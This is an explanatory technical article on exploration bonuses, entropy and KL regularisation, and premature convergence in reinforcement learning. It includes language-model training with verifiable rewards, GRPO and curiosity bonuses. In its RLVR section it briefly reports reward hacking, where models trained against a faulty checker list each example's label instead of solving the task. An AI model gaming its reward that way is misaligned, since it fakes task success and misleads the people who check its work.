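# Exploration bonuses and reward regularisation in reinforcement learning

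## How reinforcement learning settles on an inferior solution

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right answer. It tries an action, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. Engineers use RL to train game-playing programs, controllers for walking robots and, more recently, language models that solve mathematics and programming problems.

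A reinforcement learning agent produces its own training data, which makes early success risky. The agent repeats actions that have earned reward, tries others less and less, and may never discover that one of them earns more. *A Survey of Exploration Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2021) describes the dilemma: an agent that has visited only a small part of its environment lacks the information to decide well, while one that keeps exploring gives up reward it could have had. Premature convergence occurs when training settles on behaviour clearly worse than the agent could have reached. A common remedy adds a term to the objective, either an exploration bonus given for novelty, surprise or information, or a regulariser that keeps behaviour random or close to some reference. Because either term changes the objective, it can also change the behaviour the agent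 finally learns.

### States, policies and gradients

An RL problem consists of an agent and an environment. At each step the agent finds itself in a state s and picks an action a; the environment answers with a reward and a new state. The agent's policy, π, is the rule for picking: π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s. The agent's aim is a high return, the sum of rewards over time with later ones discounted:

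G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The value V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it follows its policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the expected return if it takes action a in s and then follows the policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better the action is than the policy's average in that state. It is calculated on the assumption that the agent will keep following its current policy afterwards, which matters for one of the ways the agent can get stuck.

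Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters a little at a time, in the direction that raises expected return fastest. The textbook case is the softmax policy. Each action has a score, its logit θ(s,a), and the action's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. The gradient then takes a compact form, derived among other places in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019):

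∂V/∂θ(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a)

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state s. The gradient for a logit is thus the product of how often the agent is in the state, how often it takes the action there, and how good the action is. If any of these factors is close to zero, so is the gradient. In practice, the learner must estimate this product from samples, so a state or action missing from the sample contributes nothing directly to the estimate.

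Two measures of a policy's shape recur in everything that follows. Policy entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(a) log π(a), measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. It is zero when the agent always does the same thing and reaches its maximum, log K, when all K actions are equally likely. Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a policy has moved from a reference policy:

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ π(a) log [π(a)/π_ref(a)]

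The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between two policies is zero only when they agree, and it is not symmetric. For example, a policy that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05 has an entropy of 0.39 nats, against a maximum of 1.10. Its KL divergence from the uniform policy is 0.70 nats, while the uniform policy's divergence from it is 0.93.

### Language models as policies

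A language model is also a policy. The state is the prompt plus the text generated so far, and the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). Theorists often simplify this by treating a complete answer as one action.

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's answer and gives a fixed reward if it is correct. *Tulu 3* (2024), which documents a family of open language models, introduced the name. Its RLVR training set held about 30,000 prompts. Some were school and competition mathematics problems, where the checker compares the final answer with a known one, and the rest were instructions with checkable constraints. A correct answer earned a reward of 10 and any other answer earned 0, minus a KL penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the final 8-billion-parameter model, RLVR raised the score on the school mathematics benchmark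 GSM8K from 84.3% to 87.6%. Errors in the checker make the reward unreliable. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) describes models that list the label of each example instead of giving the general rule the task calls for. This is reward hacking, in which a model earns high training reward through behaviour that serves the intended goal badly.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used way to turn such rewards into updates. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate values. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dropped that network. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in that work), subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, divides by the group's standard deviation, and uses the result as the advantage of every token in the answer. If one answer in 64 is correct, its advantage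 is 7.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.13. If half are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. The division therefore gives extra weight to prompts on which nearly all answers get the same reward. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls this a bias and discusses a proposal to drop the division, though this would put less weight on hard prompts with only a few correct answers, from which the policy may learn the most.

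Researchers measure the results with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, estimated it by drawing n = 200 answers per problem, counting the c correct ones, and computing

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k)/C(n, k)

averaged over problems, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of possible k-answer draws that contain no correct answer. Their model, an early code generator, solved 28.8% of problems with one sample and 70.2% with a hundred.

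Comparing pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, at small and large k can help reveal premature convergence. If a model solves each of two problems 30% of the time, its pass@1 is 30% and its pass@20 is above 99%. If training makes it always solve one problem and never the other, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@20 falls to 50%. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which models trained with RLVR beat their base models at k = 1 but fell behind them at large k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) gives a mathematical model of this reversal, in which training shifts probability among solution strategies that prompts share. In this model, once strategies specialise, so that what suits one prompt fails on another, every update that raises pass@1 must lower the success rate on some prompt.

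### When the better behaviour never comes up

In the simplest case, reinforcement learning settles on an inferior policy because it never encounters a better alternative. Suppose an environment gives zero reward except in a few distant states, and the current policy reaches none of them. Every return is then zero, so the values, advantages and policy gradient are also zero. The policy is a stationary point, so gradient ascent leaves it unchanged, however bad it is.

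A policy can settle on an inferior solution even if it tries every action with reasonable probability. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* analyses a chain of H + 2 states with a reward only at the far end. In each state along the chain, one action out of four leads forward. If the policy gives that action a probability below 1/4 everywhere, the gradient is no larger than (1/3)^(H/4), while the policy's value falls short of the optimum by at least about (H + 1)/8. For H = 600, the gradient is below 10⁻⁷¹ and the shortfall is at least 75, on a problem where no policy can score above 601. The calculation assumes exact gradients, and an agent that estimates them from samples would very probably measure zero.

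A vanishing gradient does not guarantee a good policy, although it would in a simple hill-climbing problem with one peak. The same work bounds the shortfall by a measure of the available gradient multiplied by a mismatch factor, which is the largest ratio, over all states, of the time an optimal policy spends in a state to the time the current policy spends there. If the current policy visits everything that an optimal one would, the factor is moderate and a flat gradient does mean the policy is near-optimal. If it neglects a region that the optimal policy uses, the factor can be enormous or infinite, and the bound gives no useful guarantee. Because of the d(s) term in the gradient formula, the gradient does nothing to raise the probability of an excellent action in a state the agent never enters.

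Where training episodes begin makes a large difference. With a softmax policy, exact gradients, a small enough step size and some probability of starting in every state, gradient ascent eventually reaches the optimum. Agarwal, Henaff and colleagues (2020), in *PC-PG*, contrast this with an agent that always starts in the same place, where standard policy-gradient methods may need a number of samples exponential in the horizon because they do not actively explore. Algorithms that seek out unfamiliar states need only a polynomial number in small, finite problems, so the difficulty comes from the method rather than the environment.

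RLVR has the same weakness. If all the answers in a GRPO group are wrong, each reward equals the group mean and all advantages are zero. *Self-Evolution Reasoner* (2026) lists this stagnation among RLVR's fundamental limitations. It happens often on hard problems. With groups of 64, a model that solves a problem 1% of the time will get every answer wrong in about 53% of groups, and one that solves it 0.1% of the time will do so in about 94%.

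The relevant quantity is coverage, which is how readily a policy produces an optimal answer when sampled. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, measure it by the expected number of attempts before an optimal answer appears, averaged over prompts, so a lower number means better coverage. A model can have poor coverage even if it is able to solve the problem. Cui, Long and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Knows Another Way*, found that samples tend to concentrate on one dominant strategy per problem and omit others that the model already supports.

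### When the gradient is too small or helps a rival

An agent can also sample the better action regularly and still learn almost nothing from it, because the softmax policy gradient for each action is multiplied by that action's probability, π(a|s). Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, give an example with rewards 5, 4 and 4 in which the best action has a small probability 2ε. The policy's expected reward is nearly 1 below the optimum, yet the norm of the gradient is at most 3ε. They prove that softmax policy gradient with exact gradients converges to the optimum, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. But the constant in this rate grows with the inverse square of the lowest probability the best action has during training. The constant is tolerable when the initial policy is uniform, but it can be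 very large when the initial policy strongly favours a worse action.

A small example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are 1, 0.9 and 0, shows how the probability becomes low. The policy currently chooses the actions with probabilities 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05, so expected reward is 0.05 + 0.81 + 0 = 0.86. Because there are no later steps, the gradient of expected reward with respect to each logit is the action's probability times its advantage.

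| Action | Reward | Probability | Advantage | Logit gradient | Rate of change of log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 0.05 | 0.14 | 0.007 | −0.024 |
| Middling | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.036 | +0.005 |
| Worst | 0 | 0.05 | −0.86 | −0.043 | −0.074 |

The best action has the largest advantage, and its logit rises at 0.007. But probabilities must sum to one, so an action gains probability only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average logit. That average rises at 0.031, almost entirely because of the middling action, so the best action loses probability. One update with a step size of 0.4 lowers its probability from 0.0500 to 0.0495 but raises expected reward from 0.860 to 0.861, so the reward curve would show steady progress.

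The worst action causes the trap, through a mechanism that Mei and Osband (2026) call self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. The zero-reward action lowers the average to 0.86, which makes the middling action look better than average, and since the agent takes the middling action 90% of the time, its logit moves at nearly full strength. Their remedy keeps the objective but changes the update, shrinking the contribution of actions that are both rare and worse than average. In the limiting version, which discards every action with a negative advantage, the best action's logit in the example rises at 0.005 and the middling action's falls at 0.003, so the trap is gone. The guarantee holds for policies with a separate parameter for each state and action, but they give an exact counterexample for policies that share parameters across states, as neural networks do.

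The ordinary update eventually reverses on its own. Near a policy that almost always takes the middling action, the best action starts to gain probability relative to the middling one once the ratio of the best action's probability to the worst action's reaches (r₂ − r₃)/(2(r₁ − r₂)), where r₁, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards in descending order. Here the threshold is 4.5 and the ratio starts at 1. If the middling action's reward were 0.99, the threshold would be 49.5, so the policy has more difficulty leaving the middling action when its reward is closer to the best.

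Mei and colleagues ran a nearly identical problem, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0.1, from two starting policies that both gave the worst action a 94% probability. When the best action started at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy was close to optimal after 100 steps. When the best started at 1% and the second-best at 5%, the policy first shifted towards the second-best action and took more than 7,000 steps to move away from it.

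Convergence can be far slower in problems with many states. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) constructs problems in which the number of steps needed to converge is at least the number of states raised to a power that grows exponentially with the horizon 1/(1 − γ), even with exact gradients and a favourable start. For language-model training, Huang and colleagues prove that coverage can collapse exponentially while reward keeps rising. These are worst cases, and they give little evidence of how often ordinary training runs encounter one. However, sampling makes the danger more serious than exact-gradient theory suggests, because an action whose probability falls low enough stops appearing in batches, so a policy that would have recovered slowly does not recover at all.

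### When nearby reward points the wrong way

In the three-action example, the best action always has a positive advantage, but this is not true in some environments. *Superstition in the Network* (2019) calls a game deceptive if its reward structure leads away from the optimal policy. It compares this to eating sugar, which is pleasant at the time, although eating as much as possible is bad for one's health.

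Mazes show the problem most clearly. In one from *Adaptive Combination of a Genetic Algorithm and Novelty Search for Deep Neuroevolution* (2022), the agent receives a penalty at every step equal to its distance from the exit, and 10,000 points when it arrives. An obstacle blocks the straight path, and to get around it the agent must first move away from the exit, which increases the penalty. *Learning to Score Behaviors for Guided Policy Optimization* (2019) uses a similar barrier with a simulated four-legged robot that had not yet learned to walk, and reports that the wall prevented a plain evolutionary method from learning even to move forward. Rewards can also be deceptive without being designed that way. In *Diversity-Driven Exploration Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a simulated humanoid trained with a standard algorithm learned to lean forward because this earned reward,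 but the angle made it fall over.

The gradient does not help the agent get around the wall because an action's advantage is calculated on the assumption that the agent will follow its current policy afterwards. That policy walks into the wall, so a step back only lowers the expected return. The step's advantage is therefore negative, and the update correctly makes it less likely. Sampling the single step more often gives the same result. The agent has to complete all or nearly all of the detour before any part of it appears worthwhile.

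### Two families of remedy

An exploration bonus changes the reward. At each step the agent receives

r_total = r_task + β·b

where r_task is the task reward, the one that expresses what the designer wants, b is the bonus and β is the bonus weight. The bonus might be large in states the agent has seldom visited, or after transitions it failed to predict, and it usually shrinks as experience accumulates. Since it enters the return, it also raises the value of earlier actions that lead to it. On the long chain, where task reward is silent until the very end, a bonus for new states pays for each link along the way. In the maze it can make the retreat worthwhile, provided it outweighs the extra penalty.

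A regulariser changes the objective through the policy's own probabilities. The general form is

J(π) = E[G] + α·E[H(π)] − λ·E[KL(π‖π_ref)]

where E denotes an average over what the agent encounters, α is the entropy coefficient and λ is the KL weight. Most systems use one of the two terms, some use both. The entropy term resists the concentration of probability seen in the three-action example. It does much less for the chain, because even a perfectly random agent has an exponentially small chance of walking to the end. The KL term anchors the policy to a reference, usually the model from which training began, and thus to whatever variety and skill that model had.

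Adding an exploration bonus or a regularisation term to the task reward generally changes which policy is optimal. In the three-action problem, a lasting bonus that is 0.11 larger for the middling action than for the best one makes the middling action optimal. An entropy term with a fixed coefficient leads to what Mei and Osband call "a biased optimum", a policy that keeps taking inferior actions some of the time. A KL penalty biases the learned policy towards the reference policy's behaviour, both good and bad.

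Designers often add a reward for closing the distance to a goal because the task reward alone is too sparse to learn from. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) shows that this added reward can itself create a local optimum, where the agent stops because every small move away reduces its reward. Its proposed remedy is another term that pushes the agent away from such optima, but that term can create new ones if its target is badly chosen.

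## Bonuses for rarely visited states

The simplest exploration bonus rewards the agent for trying what it has seldom tried. It rests on the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, under which, as Amin and colleagues explain, an agent prefers actions whose values are uncertain. The agent treats a poorly known action as though it were about as good as the evidence still allows. If the action is good, the agent has found an improvement. If it is bad, the agent learns this from the extra trials and stops trying it. By contrast, an agent that explores purely at random keeps trying actions it already knows to be poor.

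### Optimism with a single state

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a bandit problem, which has one state and several actions, or arms, each paying random rewards around a fixed mean. Let N(a) be the number of times the agent has pulled arm a. At each turn it pulls the arm with the highest score:

score(a) = average reward of a + β/√N(a)

Suppose that β is 1. Arm A has averaged 0.5 over 100 pulls, so its score is 0.5 + 1/10 = 0.6. Arm B has averaged 0.4 over 4 pulls, so its score is 0.4 + 1/2 = 0.9. The agent pulls B again despite its lower average, because four pulls are weak evidence about its mean.

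If B keeps averaging 0.4, its score falls to 0.6 by the 25th pull, equal to A's. The agent then divides its pulls between the two for a while, but B never gets past 100 pulls, because its score would then be 0.5, which A's average matches even without a bonus. If B's true mean is 0.7, the extra pulls raise its average and the agent keeps choosing it. The square root is suitable because the average of N independent rewards typically differs from the true mean by an amount proportional to 1/√N, so the bonus shrinks at the same rate as the error it allows for.

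The bonus distorts the objective less as it fades. In the earlier problem with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, a lasting bonus could make the middling action optimal. A count bonus with β = 1 can do so only briefly. After a little over 100 tries, the middling action's bonus is smaller than the 0.1 difference in reward, so it can no longer make that action optimal.

With a constant β, the agent can permanently abandon the best arm. If that arm has an unlucky start, its score can drop below the average of a worse arm. The agent then stops pulling the best arm, so its count stops growing and its score never recovers. *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analyses UCB1 (for upper confidence bound), which replaces β with √(2 ln t), where t is the total number of pulls so far. This numerator grows slowly, raising a neglected arm's score until the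 agent pulls it again.

They prove that if an arm's mean is Δ below the best, UCB1 pulls it on average at most

8 ln n/Δ² + 1 + π²/3

times in n pulls. With a gap of 0.1 and a million pulls, the limit is about 11,060, or 1.1% of the total. An agent with two arms that picks at random 10% of the time would pull the worse one about 50,000 times, and that number would keep growing in proportion to n. Earlier work by Lai and Robbins had shown that, under mild conditions, no strategy can do better than logarithmic growth. The theorem assumes rewards between 0 and 1 and means that do not drift.

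The proof starts from three conditions, at least one of which must hold for UCB1 to pull a worse arm: the best arm's average is below its true mean by more than its bonus, the worse arm's average is above its true mean by more than its bonus, or the gap Δ is less than twice the worse arm's bonus. For any given pair of pull counts, the first two conditions each have a probability of at most t⁻⁴, and these probabilities add up to a small constant over the whole run. The third condition stops holding once the worse arm has been pulled 8 ln n/Δ² times.

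In Auer and colleagues' simulations, random exploration at a well-tuned, declining rate almost always did best, but its performance fell quickly when the rate was poorly tuned. A variant of UCB1 that also estimates each arm's variance usually did almost as well without such tuning, though Auer and colleagues could not prove a regret bound for it.

### From arms to states

With many states, the agent also has to be optimistic about places it could reach later. Strehl and Littman (2008), in *An analysis of model-based Interval Estimation for Markov Decision Processes*, study algorithms that do this with a learned model of the environment. Their version with an explicit bonus, MBIE-EB, keeps a count N(s,a) for every state and action, estimates average rewards R̂ and transition probabilities P̂ from experience, and then solves

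Q(s,a) = R̂(s,a) + γ Σ P̂(s′|s,a) max Q(s′,a′) + β/√N(s,a)

where the sum runs over next states s′ and the maximum over next actions a′. Because the bonus sits inside the equation for Q, an agent on the long chain of the previous section heads for the edge of what it knows.

This guarantee is called PAC-MDP, short for "probably approximately correct in Markov decision processes". With high probability, the number of steps on which the agent behaves clearly worse than optimally is at most a polynomial in the number of states and actions, the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ) and the required accuracy. R-MAX, an older algorithm with the same kind of guarantee, uses a threshold instead of a gradual bonus. It assigns the highest possible value to any state-action pair tried fewer than a set number of times, and uses its estimates after that. Both results assume a finite environment with fixed rules,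 bounded rewards, a fully visible state, and a bonus or threshold large enough for the chosen accuracy.

A bonus that shrinks too fast loses the PAC-MDP guarantee. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, cite a proof by Kolter and Ng that no algorithm can be PAC-MDP if its bonus stays below β/N, where N is the number of visits, for any constant β. After 100 visits, 1/N is 0.01, but the estimated average reward is typically still off by about a tenth of the rewards' standard deviation, so the agent can wrongly reject the best action.

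Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks in place of tables, also uses bonuses, but without many of the conditions the proofs rely on. *#Exploration* (Tang, Houthooft and colleagues, 2016) points out that the classic algorithms solve the whole model before each action, so a bonus immediately affects values everywhere. A deep RL agent learns about the bonus only gradually, from episodes it has played. It also receives the bonus only after reaching a new state, whereas in MBIE-EB an untried action has a high value in advance. The deep RL agent therefore still depends on undirected exploration to reach new states by chance.

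### Counting when no state repeats

A table of counts is useless if the agent never sees the same state twice, as is nearly always the case with camera images or video-game screens. Bellemare and colleagues replace the table with a density model, which assigns a probability to each possible observation and adjusts after each one. Let ρ be the probability of observation x before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability just afterwards. For a model that simply counted, ρ would be N/n and ρ′ would be (N + 1)/(n + 1). The pseudo-count N̂ and pseudo-total n̂ are the numbers that make the same equations true of any model:

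ρ = N̂/n̂ and ρ′ = (N̂ + 1)/(n̂ + 1)

The left-hand equation gives N̂ = n̂ρ. Substituting this into the other gives n̂(ρ′ − ρ) = 1 − ρ′, and so

N̂ = ρ(1 − ρ′)/(ρ′ − ρ)

If one more sighting of x raises its probability by a large proportion, x is novel and N̂ is small, whereas N̂ is large if the probability hardly changes.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, work through a predictor for four symbols that adds one to each symbol's count. After t observations, N of them x, it gives x probability ρ = (N + 1)/(t + 4), and after one more x it gives ρ′ = (N + 2)/(t + 5). Both 1 − ρ′ and ρ′ − ρ contain the factor t + 3 − N, which cancels in the pseudo-count formula and leaves N̂ = N + 1, the true count plus one. For example, if x makes up two of six observations, then ρ = 3/10, ρ′ = 4/11 and N̂ = 3. A symbol the agent has never seen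 has a pseudo-count of one, so it earns a finite bonus of β.

Bellemare and colleagues tested pseudo-counts on raw Atari screens. In Freeway, a game in which a chicken crosses a road, the pseudo-count for reaching the far side was almost zero at the first crossing, then grew roughly in line with the true count while remaining a fraction of it. Their bonus was 0.05/√(N̂ + 0.01), which equals 0.5 for a new screen and 0.005 at a pseudo-count of 100. In Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many traps and few rewards, an agent with this bonus learned within 50 million frames to pass through 15 of the first level's 24 rooms. Most earlier agents had scored close to zero. Across 60 Atari games, one standard algorithm failed to learn in 15 games without the bonus and in 10 with it.

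Whether a pseudo-count bonus fades depends on the density model. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which substitutes a neural image model called PixelCNN, notes that the theory requires the model's rate of learning to decay over time. If the model instead uses a constant step size c, so that ρ′ = ρ + c(1 − ρ), the formula gives N̂ = ρ(1 − c)/c. With c = 0.01 and an observation that makes up a tenth of experience, the pseudo-count settles near 9.9 however many more times the agent sees the observation, so the bonus becomes a permanent part of the reward.

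Accurate counts do not ensure useful exploration either, because they measure how varied the observations are, and an agent can see varied observations without learning much. Viteri and colleagues show this with an example in which an alarm rings either once or never. At the start, the agent can inspect the alarm or keep a display running. Inspecting the alarm reveals whether it will ever ring but leaves the display switched off, while the display shows random symbols that carry no information about the alarm. They prove that over any horizon of 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises the count bonus skips the inspection. The proof assumes that the agent has no task reward, and the preference disappears when policies are compared by their long-run average bonus per step, which tends to zero for every policy.

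### Hash codes and ellipses

Tang and colleagues count visits in large state spaces with less computation by grouping similar states and counting visits to each group. Their method multiplies a vector describing the state by a fixed random matrix with k rows and keeps only the signs of the results, which gives a k-bit code φ(s). The bonus is β/√n(φ(s)), where n(φ(s)) is the number of times that code has come up.

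The number of bits sets how finely the method distinguishes states. Two vectors 18 degrees apart agree on any one bit with probability 0.9, so they share a whole code about 19% of the time with 16 bits and about 0.1% of the time with 64. With too few bits, one visit reduces the bonus for many different states, and with too many, every state looks new and the bonus never fades.

On four simulated control tasks with sparse rewards, a standard policy-gradient method with random noise in its actions never reached the goal, while the same method with hashed counts reached it in all four. Performance also depends on what information the hash codes contain. In Montezuma's Revenge, the method scored 0 points with codes computed from raw pixels, 75 with codes from a neural network trained to compress the screen, and 238 with codes from hand-designed image features.

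Henaff, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploration via Elliptical Episodic Bonuses*, avoid dividing states into groups. Their method, E3B, describes each state by a feature vector φ(s) and computes

b(s) = φ(s)ᵀ C⁻¹ φ(s), where C = λI + Σ φ(sᵢ)φ(sᵢ)ᵀ

The sum runs over the states visited earlier in the episode, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small positive number that makes C invertible. C measures how much of the agent's experience lies in each direction of feature space, and the bonus is large for states in a direction with little experience.

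Suppose there are two features, λ = 1, and the agent has visited nine states, all with features (1, 0). C is then diagonal with entries 10 and 1. Another state at (1, 0) has a bonus of 0.1, a state at (0, 1) has a bonus of 1, and a state at (0.71, 0.71) has a bonus of about 0.55. Points with equal bonuses form an ellipse, which gives the method its name. If every state has its own feature, the bonus reduces to 1/(N + λ), which is close to 1/N. The classic count bonus is roughly the square root of this.

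The features come from a network that learns to predict which action the agent took between two consecutive states. Encoding things the agent cannot influence does little to improve these predictions. Henaff and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose camera captures a clock, a television and trees outside the window, which together make every image unique. They observed the same problem in MiniHack, a set of tasks based on the dungeon game NetHack, where a time counter in the observations alone made an exact-count method fail completely. Counting only the agent's position worked on one task and counting only the game's text messages worked on another, but neither worked on both. Researchers have since applied elliptical bonuses to the hidden states of language models.

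### Lifelong and per-episode novelty

E3B resets its sum every episode, while the classic methods count over all of training. *A Study of Global and Episodic Bonuses for Exploration in Contextual MDPs* (Henaff, Jiang and Raileanu, 2023) compares the two approaches on MiniHack. The lifelong bonus is 1/√N. The per-episode bonus is 1 the first time the agent meets something in an episode and 0 afterwards. The paper also tests the product of the two bonuses. Rewards are averages over five runs, with a maximum of about 1.

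| Task | Number of maps | What the agent counts | Lifelong | Per-episode | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRoom | 1 | positions | 0.99 | 0.83 | |
| MultiRoom | 3 | positions | 0.59 | 0.92 | |
| MultiRoom | 10 | positions | 0.02 | 0.78 | |
| MultiRoom | new every episode | positions | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Corridors | 1 | positions | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.91 |
| KeyRoom | new every episode | messages | 0.97 | 0.89 | 0.99 |
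| MultiRoom | new every episode | messages | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.97 |

Lifelong counts of visited positions fail when maps change, because the counts carry over from one map to the next. If the agent often visited the top-left corner of earlier maps, that corner earns almost no bonus on the current map, even if the goal is there. Counts of messages transfer much better, since "The door opens!" marks progress on every map.

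The per-episode bonus has the opposite weakness. If there are several corridors, each so long that walking it takes a whole episode, and only one ends in a reward, the agent earns the same per-episode bonus in every corridor and has no reason to switch. A lifelong bonus gradually runs out in the corridor the agent keeps using, which pushes the agent to try the others.

Multiplying the bonuses gave good results on all four tasks where Henaff and colleagues tried it. On 16 MiniHack tasks, multiplying E3B by a lifelong bonus improved the median score, while adding the two brought no meaningful gain. They think this is probably because the lifelong bonus shrinks during training, so the per-episode bonus comes to dominate a sum, whereas the lifelong bonus still affects a product at any scale. In photorealistic houses, however, the product led to worse exploration than E3B alone.

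A lifelong count bonus, or a product that contains one, fades over training, so it distorts the objective only temporarily. A purely per-episode bonus is as large in the millionth episode as in the first, so the agent permanently optimises something other than the task reward.

Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026), in *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, found that the E3B exploration bonus helped in some cases and hurt in others. In their maze task, the agent must discover an invisible path by trial and error and remember it, because a step off the path returns the agent to the start. They added a penalty of 1/128 for each wrong step, which leaves the best policy unchanged. With this penalty and no bonus, all six network types ended with a success rate of zero over ten runs each. With E3B added at a weight of 0.03, the five types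 with memory succeeded in 17% to 58% of episodes, about as often as with E3B and no penalty. The type without memory stayed at zero. But when the task reward already gave 0.1 for each step of progress along the path, adding E3B made four of the five memory networks worse. One of them fell from 75% to 61%.

### Novelty of whole behaviours

A bonus can also depend on a complete episode instead of a single state. *Improving Exploration in Evolution Strategies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Conti, Madhavan and colleagues, 2017) added such a bonus to evolution strategies, which train a network without backpropagation. In each generation, the algorithm makes thousands of copies of the policy's parameters with random noise added, runs each copy for a full episode, and shifts the parameters towards the noise that scored well. A short description summarises each policy's behaviour; in the walking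 task, it was the final position of a simulated humanoid. An archive stores the descriptions of earlier policies, and a policy's novelty is the average squared distance from its description to the ten nearest in the archive.

To test whether novelty helps when rewards are deceptive, they placed a three-sided enclosure a short way in front of the humanoid and rewarded it for distance travelled forwards. Walking straight ahead earns reward until the humanoid is inside the enclosure, where it must turn back before it can make further progress. They compared four ways of scoring a policy. The table gives the median over ten runs of the best policy's reward, both with the enclosure and on open ground. The two columns use different reward functions.

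| Scoring | Open ground | With the trap |
|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 8,098.5 | 5.3 |
| Novelty only | 6,010.5 | 16.5 |
| Equal parts reward and novelty | 6,756.9 | 31.2 |
| Adaptive mixture | 7,923.1 | 37.1 |

With reward alone, every run ended trapped in the enclosure. Novelty gets agents out because it does not depend on the reward gradient. Once the archive contains many policies that finish inside the enclosure, finishing there again scores little, while a policy that ends up beside it scores well even if it has made less forward progress. Because each score covers a whole episode, the algorithm can reward a complete detour even if the first step brings no advantage by itself.

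The adaptive mixture scored each policy by w × reward + (1 − w) × novelty, after converting both to ranks so that neither dominated because of its scale. The weight w started at 1, so only reward counted at first. It dropped by 0.05 whenever 50 generations passed without a new best reward and rose by 0.05 with each new best, up to a maximum of 1. Like the reward-only agents, these agents first walked into the trap, but they left it as the weight on novelty grew. On open ground, where novelty was unnecessary, their results were not significantly different from those of the reward-only agents, whereas agents with a fixed, equal weighting of reward and novelty did worse.

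The schedule can be too slow. In the Atari game Seaquest, agents trained on reward alone dived to the bottom to shoot fish and never came up for air. Agents trained with the adaptive version learned the same behaviour and kept it, because w could be reduced at most four times in 200 generations and so could not drop below 0.8. When Conti and colleagues adjusted w every 10 generations, the agents stopped doing this and performed as well as those trained with the equal mixture.

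Novelty may not fully explain the walking results. The three methods that used it also maintained five agents and gave more training to those with more novel behaviour, and Conti and colleagues did not separate the effect of this training scheme from that of novelty. Describing behaviour by final position also suited a task about getting around a wall. For Atari games, they described behaviour by the console's full memory contents, and novelty alone usually scored below reward alone. *Utilizing Novelty-based Evolution Strategies to Train Transformers in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the approach to transformers, the type of network used in language models.

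In all four versions, training returned the policy with the highest task reward found at any point, so novelty influenced where the search went but not how the final policy was selected.

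## Bonuses for surprise and for information gained

Count-based bonuses require deciding which states are similar enough to share a count. An alternative is to train a neural network to predict something about the agent's experience and use its prediction error as the bonus. Networks usually make smaller errors on inputs that resemble their training data, so a large error suggests that the agent has reached something unfamiliar. As the agent returns and the network trains on the resulting data, both the error and the bonus fall.

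### Curiosity as prediction error

The most direct version uses a forward model, which predicts the next state s′ from the current state s and the action a. Let φ(s) be a vector of features that describes a state. The bonus is the surprisal of the new features, −log p(φ(s′)|s,a), which is large when the model gave them a low probability. If the model's forecast is a bell curve of fixed width around a single prediction f(s,a), the surprisal equals, up to scale and a constant, the squared error

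b = ‖f(s,a) − φ(s′)‖²

The simplest features are the pixels themselves. But an agent watching leaves move in a breeze would then keep earning a bonus, because no model can predict where each leaf will be. The leaves have no bearing on anything the agent does. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) gives this example and argues that the features should cover only what the agent controls and what can affect it, such as another driver's car.

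Their method learns such features by training an inverse model to predict the agent's action a from φ(s) and φ(s′). E3B later adopted the same kind of network. The leaves don't help predict the action, so this training doesn't push φ to represent them. A forward model then predicts φ(s′) from φ(s) and a, and its squared error is the bonus.

Pathak and colleagues tested the method in a nine-room maze built on the game Doom, where the only reward was 1 for finding a vest. When the agent started 270 steps from the vest, a standard policy-gradient method failed, but adding a curiosity bonus worked whether the agent predicted pixels or learned features. At 350 steps, only the agent that predicted learned features succeeded, with a perfect score in 66% of runs. When white noise covered 40% of the image in the 270-step task, that agent still solved it, but the one that predicted pixels struggled.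 Agents given random numbers in place of the bonus never found the vest, so the benefit did not come merely from adding randomness to the reward.

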